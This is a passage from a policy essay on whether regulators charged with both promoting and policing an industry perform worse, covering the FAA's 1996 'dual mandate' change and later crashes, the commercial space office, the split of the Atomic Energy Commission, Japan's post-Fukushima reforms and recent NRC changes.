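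Six days later Wyden described the same text to the Senate in different terms. According to the Congressional Record, he announced that the bill eliminated the dual mandate and made safety "paramount" at the FAA. Until that day, he said, the law had required the agency to promote air commerce but also keep an eye on safety. He had sponsored the amendment in committee, where it passed unanimously.

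Both descriptions fit part of the text, but where they conflict, the conferees' deserves more weight. Courts generally treat a conference report as better evidence of what Congress meant than one senator's speech, because members of both houses agreed to it. The conferees' description also matches what happened, since section 401 moved no staff and changed no reporting lines. Senators also did not seem to want the FAA to stop caring about growth. In that day's debate, Stevens praised the departing Administrator, David Hinson, for creating an FAA that "wants and understands growth in the industry".

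Other parts of the bill kept cost as a factor in the FAA's rulemaking. The conferees gave the Administrator more independence from the Department of Transportation, but the Secretary still had to approve any rule likely to cost $50 million or more a year. They also told the FAA to review old rules that cost $25 million or more a year and consider whether it still needed them in their existing form. A rule on cargo holds that cost airlines $350 million over three years would have needed the Secretary's approval. So would a rule on Wyden's flight recorders, if they carried the "huge price tag" he imagined.

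In the multitask model, officials neglect safety because their overseers cannot see it, and rewording the statute does not make it easier to see. Another of Wyden's provisions came closer to the problem by having the NTSB publish accident data in a form the public could use. He complained that travellers could find out whether their bags might be crushed or their flights would arrive on time, but had to file a freedom of information request to learn whether the FAA had fined an airline for violating a major safety law. Yet the section straight after "Elimination of dual mandate" let the FAA withhold safety information that companies volunteered, if publishing it would discourage them from volunteering more. There is a good reason for that rule, but it also means that the regulator and the airline may know about a problem that nobody outside can see.

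### Airlines as customers

Seven years after Congress made safety the highest priority, the FAA's safety offices adopted a Customer Service Initiative. The customers were the airlines and manufacturers the offices regulated, and the policy invited them to ask managers to review an inspector's decision.

The policy became a scandal in 2008. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines had told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline that reports its own violation and fixes it at once can escape a fine. Southwest kept flying the aircraft, and the FAA supervisor overseeing its maintenance allowed it. The 737s made 1,451 more flights over about nine days before the airline finished checking them, and several had cracks. Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, testified to the House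 transportation committee in April 2008 that managers had protected the airline and dismissed their warnings. The FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine the month before the hearing, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. That year a new Administrator, Randy Babbitt, ended the practice of calling airlines customers.

Nothing in the record suggests that the supervisor was thinking about the surviving statutory duty to encourage aviation. The case looks more like regulatory capture, since the supervisor was friendly with a former FAA colleague who then worked for Southwest. The words "highest priorities" did not stop senior officials from adopting a policy that treated regulated firms as clients. Pressure from inspectors, the press and a committee chairman, James Oberstar, ended it.

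### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was the most serious test of the reworded mandate. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS, acting on a false reading from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA had certified the aircraft with much help from Boeing. The 1958 Act allowed the agency to delegate work to private persons, and since 2009 Boeing has run an authorised unit whose members check compliance for the FAA but are paid by Boeing. At the time of the crashes the unit had roughly 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 staff. Delegation gives the agency engineers it could not afford to hire, but it relies on a company's own employees to find faults in an aircraft the company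 wants to sell.

After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House transportation committee concluded in their final report of September 2020 that Boeing had kept important information from the FAA, including a 2012 simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew of such problems and did not pass them on. The staff also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, for instance over whether debris from a broken engine could cut the cables that move the rudder. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a correction, and the Ethiopian crash happened before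 the correction was ready.

This is strong evidence that the FAA was not independent enough of Boeing in practice, but weaker evidence about the wording of the mandate. The agency had too few engineers, and a safety-only FAA with the same budget would also have had to choose between delegating certification work and approving fewer aircraft. Boeing had also withheld facts that any regulator would have needed. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation was less critical in January 2020, judging the certification system effective and recommending that the FAA keep delegating.

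Congress had also been pushing in the other direction. On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law telling the FAA to set targets for certification, including fewer delays and full use of delegation. Delays are easier to measure than the quality of a safety review. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the same law gave the Secretary of Transportation a new duty to "facilitate and vigorously defend" foreign approvals of American aerospace products. Congress also added a subsection headed "Promotion" to the aviation code, 22 years after it had cut "promoting" from a different part of the code.

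Congress responded quite differently to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes than it had to ValuJet. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it in company units, barred managers from interfering with them, and made manufacturers disclose information about safety-critical systems. The agency may no longer delegate decisions on certain critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions change lines of accountability and access to safety information, and they separate functions inside Boeing as much as inside the government. They address the failures investigators found more directly than another declaration about priorities would have.

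### The position in 2025 and 2026

It is still unclear how well those reforms work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA capped Boeing's production at 38 of the aircraft a month, a costly limit on the country's largest exporter, which suggests that the agency does not always put the industry first. But Michael Whitaker, then the Administrator, told senators that June that the FAA's approach before the accident had been "too hands-off", with too much auditing of paperwork and too little inspection. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight for the blowout and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor.

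The agency has since relaxed its controls on Boeing. In September 2025 it allowed the company to resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors, and in October it raised the monthly production limit to 42. Both steps might be reasonable responses to better work at the factory, but an outsider can check the new limit far more easily than whether the work has improved.

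A different kind of failure led to the worst American air disaster in more than two decades. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. That March the NTSB reported, from data available to the FAA, that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 200 feet of each other vertically and 1,500 feet horizontally 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In January 2026 the board put much of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to act on the evidence of danger. Controllers had also relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other, a practice that kept traffic moving. The FAA runs air traffic control, so it had been judging the safety of its own service, an arrangement that Section 401 left unchanged.

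The top of the statute has changed little, but the order to the Administrator has gained duties. In July 2026 the list in the U.S. Code still opened with safety and security as the highest priorities, followed by the 1996 wording. In 2003 Congress told the FAA to encourage new construction at congested airports. It also removed the Secretary of Transportation's old power to "develop and construct a civil supersonic aircraft", a power that would have made the government both a builder and a regulator of airliners. In 2024 Congress told the agency to promote careers in aerospace and to plan how American manufacturers could export new products more easily.

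Many of these additions also serve safety. An agreement by foreign regulators to adopt American standards may make flying safer abroad and also open a market for Boeing. It is hard to say that Congress has relieved the FAA of promoting aviation when the agency has an export strategy, though its lawyers could reasonably argue that no conflict exists.

### Why the accident record does not settle it

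American airline travel became much safer after 1996. Between the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo in February 2009 and the collision of January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. A defender of section 401 might point to this record.

Flying was already becoming safer before 1996, and the trend continued in countries that made no such change to their laws. Airlines fitted devices that warn pilots of nearby aircraft and rising ground. Engines failed less often, simulators improved, and crews trained to challenge a captain's mistakes. In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years. The FAA and the airlines formed a joint team that studied past accidents and chose the fixes likely to save the most lives. That team depended on the kind of cooperation between regulator and industry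 that critics of the dual mandate distrust.

Fatal airline accidents are also too rare to reveal a modest effect. Suppose the country could expect three a year, and the new wording prevented one in ten. Over a decade the expected total would fall from 30 to 27. Chance alone would commonly move the total by five or six either way, so a researcher could not tell from it whether the reform had worked. For the same reason, the 737 MAX crashes do not prove that section 401 had no effect. A better test would compare decisions, such as whether the FAA accepted more of the NTSB's expensive recommendations after 1996 than before. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the ValuJet crash itself made officials more cautious.

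### Rockets

Congress never removed the mandate to promote from one part of the FAA, the Office of Commercial Space Transportation, which licenses private rocket launches and re-entries. The office began in the Department of Transportation in 1984 and joined the FAA in 1995, a year before the debate on the dual mandate. The Senate's 1996 bill contained a title amending the launch law, but the House bill had no such provision and the conferees left it out. The law still directs the Secretary of Transportation, who acts through the FAA, to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches while protecting the public.

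The safety rules mostly protect people who are not on board. The FAA issued a regulation known as Part 450 in 2020, and holders of older licences had to move to it by March 2026. It limits expected casualties among the public as a whole to one in 10,000 launches, and the risk to any one person to one in a million. Operators have to explain the dangers to passengers and obtain their written consent. Congress has barred the FAA from writing most rules for passenger safety until 2028, on the argument that early rules would freeze the design of a young technology.

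A 2014 accident suggests how an agency's promotional role can affect its staff. SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane meant for tourists, broke up over California, killing its co-pilot. The NTSB learned that staff in the FAA's space office had felt pressure to finish their reviews within the legal limit of 120 days, and that managers had filtered out some of their technical questions as unrelated to public safety. The managers' reading of the law was defensible, however, because Congress had told the office to protect the public on the ground rather than the crew.

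More recent disputes have mostly involved SpaceX, by far the largest launch company, and have come from both the company and its critics. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fines of $633,009 for alleged licence violations in two SpaceX launches, and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, threatened to sue the agency for overreach. Environmental groups had sued the FAA in 2023, arguing that it approved launches of the Starship rocket in Texas with too little study of the environmental damage. A federal judge ruled for the agency in September 2025. Two Starships broke up in early 2025 and scattered debris over the Caribbean, forcing airliners to divert or wait. The FAA widened the area it closes to aircraft, and that May it raised SpaceX's limit on Texas launches from five a year to 25.

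In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to speed up launch licensing and environmental review and to reconsider Part 450. He also made the head of the space office a political appointee, which gives the White House more direct control over the official who both promotes and regulates launches.

The FAA's space office kept its duty to promote its industry, while the aviation side had its duty trimmed. The two are a poor comparison, because rockets are new, fly rarely and carry few people, and no licensed launch has killed a bystander. Still, the space office has fined its largest licensee despite its duty to promote, and the aviation side treated airlines as customers without one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the space office in 2006 and thought its two roles tolerable while the industry was small. It suggested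 that Congress revisit them if space tourism grew. Congress has since extended the bar on passenger rules several times and left the dual role in place, although it had split the nuclear agency in 1974 over much the same complaint.

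## Splitting the agency: nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress split in 1974, had no industry to promote or regulate when it began in 1946. It ran a government monopoly on atomic technology, mostly to make weapons. By the early 1950s, American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in nuclear electricity, so Congress opened the technology to private companies through the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act directed the AEC to encourage those companies and to protect the public from radiation, while the agency went on making bombs. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these three jobs were in many ways inseparable but incompatible in one agency. Both were then historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors today.

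Most companies hesitated to build reactors because they cost far more than coal plants and few people in the industry expected quick profits. The AEC waived its charges for government fuel for seven years, did research for companies in its own laboratories and tried to keep its safety rules from scaring investors away. Willard Libby, a commissioner, worried in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which both houses of Congress oversaw the agency, was even more impatient for reactors, and it could easily count how many were built. In 1956 two of its members proposed making the AEC build six reactors itself, and the bill narrowly failed.

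### A permit on Lake Erie

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the staff were still reviewing the application, Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the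 ACRS report.

Walker and Wellock's explanation of the vote is close to the multitask model. Safety was a matter of judgement, while a reactor under construction was visible progress. Officials found it easier to assume that science would settle the doubts than that companies would build reactors. But they kept the power to refuse an operating licence until the company had answered the committee's questions. The reactor started up in 1963. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though very little radioactivity escaped.

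Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, had his staff study whether to put regulation in a separate agency. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead made licensing more open by writing the ACRS into law, making its reports on licences public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor.

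The agency also separated its regulators from the rest of its staff, putting them under their own director in 1961 and moving them to a different site in 1963. In 1964 the regulatory staff opposed a reactor that the Pacific Gas and Electric Company planned near the San Andreas fault, at Bodega Head, California. According to a longer online NRC history, the ACRS had endorsed the company's design, which would have set the reactor on a bed of special sand so that it could survive a three-foot shift in the ground. The staff objected that nobody could test the idea, and the company withdrew.

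The same staff were less cautious about a site at Malibu. They supported the utility's application and urged the US Geological Survey to describe the chance of ground movement there as "negligible" instead of "very low". The Survey did so. A licensing board heard more than sixty witnesses and ruled in 1966 that the utility must redesign the plant to withstand such movement. Bodega Head shows that a combined agency could refuse a reactor, but at Malibu the safer result came from opponents who had their own geologist and a board willing to listen to him.

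### Figures that stayed unpublished

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The AEC published the report, known as WASH-740, along with its view, based on a poll of experts, that the chance of such an accident was roughly one in a million per reactor per year. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the casualty estimate for years, and in 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update.

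The new figures were worse, because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC hoped a good estimate of the probability would put them in context. One contractor, working from very little data, could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With the 1,000 reactors that planners imagined, that allowed up to two major accidents a year. Another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The staff decided that the estimates were useless. The AEC did not publish the update and refused requests for it from nuclear opponents and then from Senator Mike Gravel,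 though it promised him a new study.

A regulator with no promotional duty would also have struggled to estimate the probability of an accident. But the harm an accident would cause could be estimated without knowing its probability, and in 1957 the AEC had published such estimates beside a probability that was little better than a guess. The difference in the 1960s was that the casualty figures had become an obstacle to a programme the agency was trying to expand.

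Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study promised to Gravel, which appeared in October 1975. It concluded that reactors were much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes. By then the NRC had replaced the AEC as regulator. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary after critics argued that the data did not support the comparisons. Regulators still use the study's method.

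### Emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In 1966 AEC experts realised that the containment buildings around the new, larger reactors might not hold a melted core, which made the emergency system the public's main protection. The AEC had been planning a test reactor to study such accidents since the early 1960s, but it diverted money from that project to the breeder programme, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal".

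In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor. About 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was crude, and the AEC's staff believed the problem could soon be solved. But the agency tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. At the time, utilities were complaining about slow licensing, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to back the breeder. Before its own task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim rules that limited how hot reactors could run.

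The rules satisfied few people outside the agency, and in January 1972 the AEC opened public hearings on them. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, called the rules vague and meaningless, and some of the AEC's own experts also questioned them in testimony. Opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. Walker and Wellock call the changes in the final rule small but important.

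This is better evidence of a conflict than the 1956 permit, because the agency moved money from safety research to development and hid an inconvenient result for reasons related to development. It is weaker evidence that the reactors were unsafe, because when the delayed test reactor simulated large pipe breaks, from 1978 on, its core stayed cooler than the rules had assumed. The AEC may have judged the hardware correctly, but outsiders had no reason to trust its judgement.

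### Calvert Cliffs

The AEC lost in court over its handling of the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. This duty was separate from both reactor safety and promotion. The AEC told its licensing boards to consider effects other than radiation only if somebody at the hearing raised them, and to rely on other agencies' assessments. It also put off considering any of these effects until March 1971. Its regulatory staff had grown by about half between 1965 and 1970 while their caseload had grown sevenfold, and officials feared that environmental reviews would make licensing much slower.

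Environmental groups sued the AEC over the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not "simply sit back, like an umpire" and wait for objections, but had to consider environmental values at every stage. The court said the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made a mockery of it.

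A regulator concerned only with radiation might have done much the same, since agencies tend to neglect duties they are given after hiring staff for other work. Some of the AEC's reasons fit that explanation. But the delay it feared most was to the industry's plants. It had also resisted regulating the hot water that reactors discharge into rivers, partly because coal plants faced no such rule and regulation would have made nuclear power less competitive.

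James Schlesinger, an economist who became chairman that summer, persuaded the other commissioners not to appeal. In October he told an industry meeting not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's "political, social, and commercial battles". The AEC's statutory duty to promote nuclear power had not changed since the year before, so a new leader could alter an agency's conduct without a new law. The new leadership did not restore the AEC's reputation, though, and critics still compared the agency to a fox guarding a henhouse.

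### What the 1974 Act moved

The industry came to want a split as well. After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster, while critics of nuclear power hoped a separate regulator would be stricter. The AEC itself asked for the separation in 1973. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

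The NRC took over licensing reactors and nuclear materials, writing safety rules and inspecting plants. Its five commissioners had fixed terms, and a president could remove them only on the same grounds as members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons programme, the national laboratories and the development of new reactors, along with research on coal and other fuels from other parts of the government. It became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

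Congress took two steps to keep the agency developing reactors from regaining control of safety. It gave the NRC its own research office, so the regulator no longer had to compete with the breeder reactor program for safety money within one budget. It also required the NRC to license some of the energy agency's own reactors, including those meant to demonstrate that a design was suitable for commercial use. This requirement became important again in 2025.

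### What the split left unsolved

Most of the NRC's staff and rules came from the AEC. The big change was that the commissioners no longer had a reactor programme to defend.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to reduce the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped. The AEC and then the NRC had concentrated on large broken pipes and paid little attention to small faults that operators could make worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson.

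Splitting the agency could not have removed that ignorance by itself. But President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter strengthened the chairman's powers but kept the five-member commission. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating data from every plant and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. In terms of the multitask model, these steps made safety easier to observe, which the 1974 Act had not done.

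Accusations that the industry had captured the NRC continued long afterwards. In 2001 the agency's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had cracked nozzles, but then let it run until February 2002. Workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to save the company money. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so the case is a reason not to expect too much from separating promotion and regulation. Regulators can still immediately see a company's losses from a shutdown.

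Reformers complain of the opposite fault. *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (POWER, 2026) summarises President Trump's executive order of May 2025, which noted that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order also criticised the NRC for charging applicants by the hour, which gives it little reason to hurry. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million getting its first design through the NRC.

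The number of reactors is poor evidence against the regulator. Utilities stopped ordering plants in 1978, before Three Mile Island, and cancelled many they had already ordered. The NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years from August 1980. When the NRC expected a wave of applications in the 2000s, Congress raised its budget by two-thirds, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, but the wave never came. Cheap natural gas explains much of the shortfall, and construction of the two reactors that did open, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, ran years late after the NRC had licensed them.

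The cost of a review is a better argument. A company that expects to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it learns whether the NRC will approve its reactor may never apply, and nobody blames the NRC for the coal smoke that the reactor would have prevented.

### Japan

Japan kept promotion and safety in one ministry. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inspected reactors as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose energy agency promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between the ministry's branches. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the prime minister's office checked NISA's reviews, but it had few staff and little power.

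On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut off all power to most of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant at Fukushima Daiichi. Three cores melted, and about 150,000 people left their homes. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, with the legal power to demand documents. Its July 2012 report called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

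The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk but did not order it to act. Years earlier, regulators had told utilities that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, and had then asked the utilities to write the justification. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but did not give NISA that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of about that height arrived.

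The commission called the relationship regulatory capture and attributed it partly to the regulators' lack of expertise, which made them dependent on the companies. That makes it hard to say how much harm the ministry's combined mandate did. The clearest sign of the mandate's effect comes from a separate episode. In 2011 Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it in 2007 to fill a public meeting on plutonium fuel with people who would speak in favour. A regulator would have no reason to do this unless it had also taken on the job of promoting the plants it inspects.

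The new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both bodies in September 2012. Parliament placed it under the environment ministry, gave it five commissioners whom both houses must approve, and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Most of its first staff still came from NISA. The Kurokawa commission had warned that new names and new people would not be enough.

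The new regulator has been much stricter. It applied new earthquake and tsunami standards to existing plants, and only 14 of the 54 reactors in the pre-accident fleet had restarted by the end of 2024. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might run beneath it, the first such refusal under its standards. The Fukushima accident might have made any regulator stricter, so the split may not be the only cause.

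The separation has also begun to weaken. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating life from the law that the regulator administers to one under the economy ministry, and let owners exclude years spent shut down from the 60-year total. The regulator's commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because no new scientific finding had prompted the change and it did not make reactors safer.

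### The international rule

Japan's old arrangement existed under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996 and seemed to forbid it. Article 8 requires each member country to set up a regulator with enough authority, money and expertise, and to take steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

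The article requires the separation of functions but does not say that the regulator must be outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2007 experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed Japan's system and judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, though they suggested the law should say so more clearly. The convention has no penalty for members that fall short. Members report on themselves and question one another at regular meetings, which can embarrass a government but would not easily reveal a conversation between an inspector and a utility.

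The IAEA combines promotion and policing. Article II of its statute, which took effect in 1957, directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help is not used for any military purpose. It helps countries use nuclear technology, publishes safety standards and sends inspectors to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, a task known as safeguards. It has much less power than the authority the United States proposed in 1946, which would have owned the dangerous nuclear plants.

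Combining promotion and policing makes more sense at the IAEA than it did at the AEC. The IAEA does not license reactors, so it never has to choose between a plant's opening date and its safety. Governments remain responsible for both. Promotion also persuades many countries to accept inspectors. Developing countries would have had little reason to open their facilities to a body that only policed them.

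In a 2014 paper, the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to start weapons programmes. Countries that want weapons may be the ones that ask for such help, and they tried to allow for this statistically. If Brown and Kaplow are right, part of the agency's promotional work makes its inspectors' job harder.

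### A new mission for the NRC

Since 2024 the United States has been moving the NRC part of the way back towards promotion. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 with support from both parties, required the agency to include in its mission statement that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The provision, reproduced in Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), also required the new statement to remain consistent with the agency's existing duty to protect the public adequately.

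World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* compares the agency's old and new mission statements. Under the old statement, the NRC regulated civilian use to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of health and safety. The statement the NRC (2025) approved in January 2025 says that it protects health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology through efficient and reliable licensing. Read literally, the new statement makes the spread of reactors the means of protecting the public, which is odd because refusing a licence can also protect people.

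Christopher Hanson, then chair of the NRC, pointed out in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* that Congress had said its instruction did not change the agency's historic independence. The word "unnecessarily" in the instruction supports his reading, because a rule that adds nothing to safety and keeps reactors from opening is bad under any mandate. The danger is in marginal cases, where officials disagree about whether a rule is necessary and the new wording gives those who want to drop it another argument.

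Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went further. According to POWER, it told the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and set a goal of increasing American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It gave the agency 18 months to rewrite all its regulations and set the same limit for decisions on new reactors. It also told the NRC to replace the assumption behind its radiation limits, that every dose carries a risk proportional to its size. Congress has never given the NRC the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power, but the president's target gives it something close to that duty.

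The following month Trump dismissed Hanson from the commission without giving a cause. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* a year later, a dismissed NRC commissioner seems unlikely to win in court. A commissioner who follows the safety law when it conflicts with the order now risks losing the job.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, a former inspector at the agency, credits the order with a long list of achievements. By the order's first anniversary, the NRC had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, in Wyoming, and renewed 18 operating licences. In March 2026 it finished a set of licensing rules for new reactor types about 21 months before the legal deadline. Officials began some of this work before the order, and it is too early for any of it to show up in accident statistics. The results show that the NRC can move faster, but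 not whether its reviewers looked less closely.

The agency is also restricting how outsiders can question its decisions. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a rule, published on 3 November 2026, that sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings and reduces the documents parties must disclose. The NRC dropped two tougher proposals, including one that would have limited which non-lawyers could represent opponents. Two weeks after publishing that rule, the agency published another on the ACRS, the committee whose doubts Strauss had dismissed in 1956. As The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports, the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals and would lose its right to propose new rules and receive a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive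 by 17 December 2026. The NRC expects it to save less than $400,000 a year, though the committee's supporters in the agency say the change will let the committee concentrate on new and difficult questions.

### Reactors without an NRC licence

Other orders Trump signed that day let some reactors avoid the NRC altogether. The energy and defence departments can authorise reactors on federal land under their own legal powers, and a White House official said the NRC would have no direct role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. One order told the energy department to approve at least three test reactors outside its laboratories, and in August 2025 the department chose 11 projects, with the developers paying the costs. A year later the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies for small reactors at military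 bases.

The energy department descends from the half of the AEC that kept the job of promoting nuclear power, and it is again judging the safety of reactors that it wants companies to build. On military bases, the defence department both buys the power and authorises the reactor. The 1974 Act let the energy agency run its own research reactors without an NRC licence, but required one for reactors that demonstrate a commercial design. The administration classifies the new test reactors as research. Yet their developers want to sell the designs, and a further rule, which the NRC completed in autumn 2026, lets companies use results from the two departments' reactors when they apply for commercial licences.

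There is a good case for that rule. At Bodega Head in 1964, the staff's decisive objection was that nobody could test the design. A working test reactor answers that kind of objection better than more calculations do. The rule does not oblige the NRC to accept the departments' conclusions. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explains that applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify where the planned plant differs from the test reactor in design, site or hazards.

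Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, told the NRC that some of the data might be classified and that the federal departments accept different levels of risk. NPR reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Energy had rewritten its safety directives for the test reactors, removed hundreds of pages, and shared the new versions with the companies without publishing them. If so, outsiders cannot easily tell how much a successful test proves.

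The NRC's own reviewers can ask for whatever they need, but enough of them must know what to look for. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency has been losing staff unusually fast and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them.

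## Do combined agencies perform worse? Performance scores and offshore drilling

The FAA and the nuclear regulators are single cases, and in each of them a new leader, a disaster or a change in the market could explain as much of the agency's performance as its mandate does. Christopher Carrigan's Harvard dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), compared 144 US federal agencies and found that regulators with another major job performed worse than the rest. But Carrigan argued that combining functions is sometimes the better choice. His main example was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated the drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

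### The White House ratings

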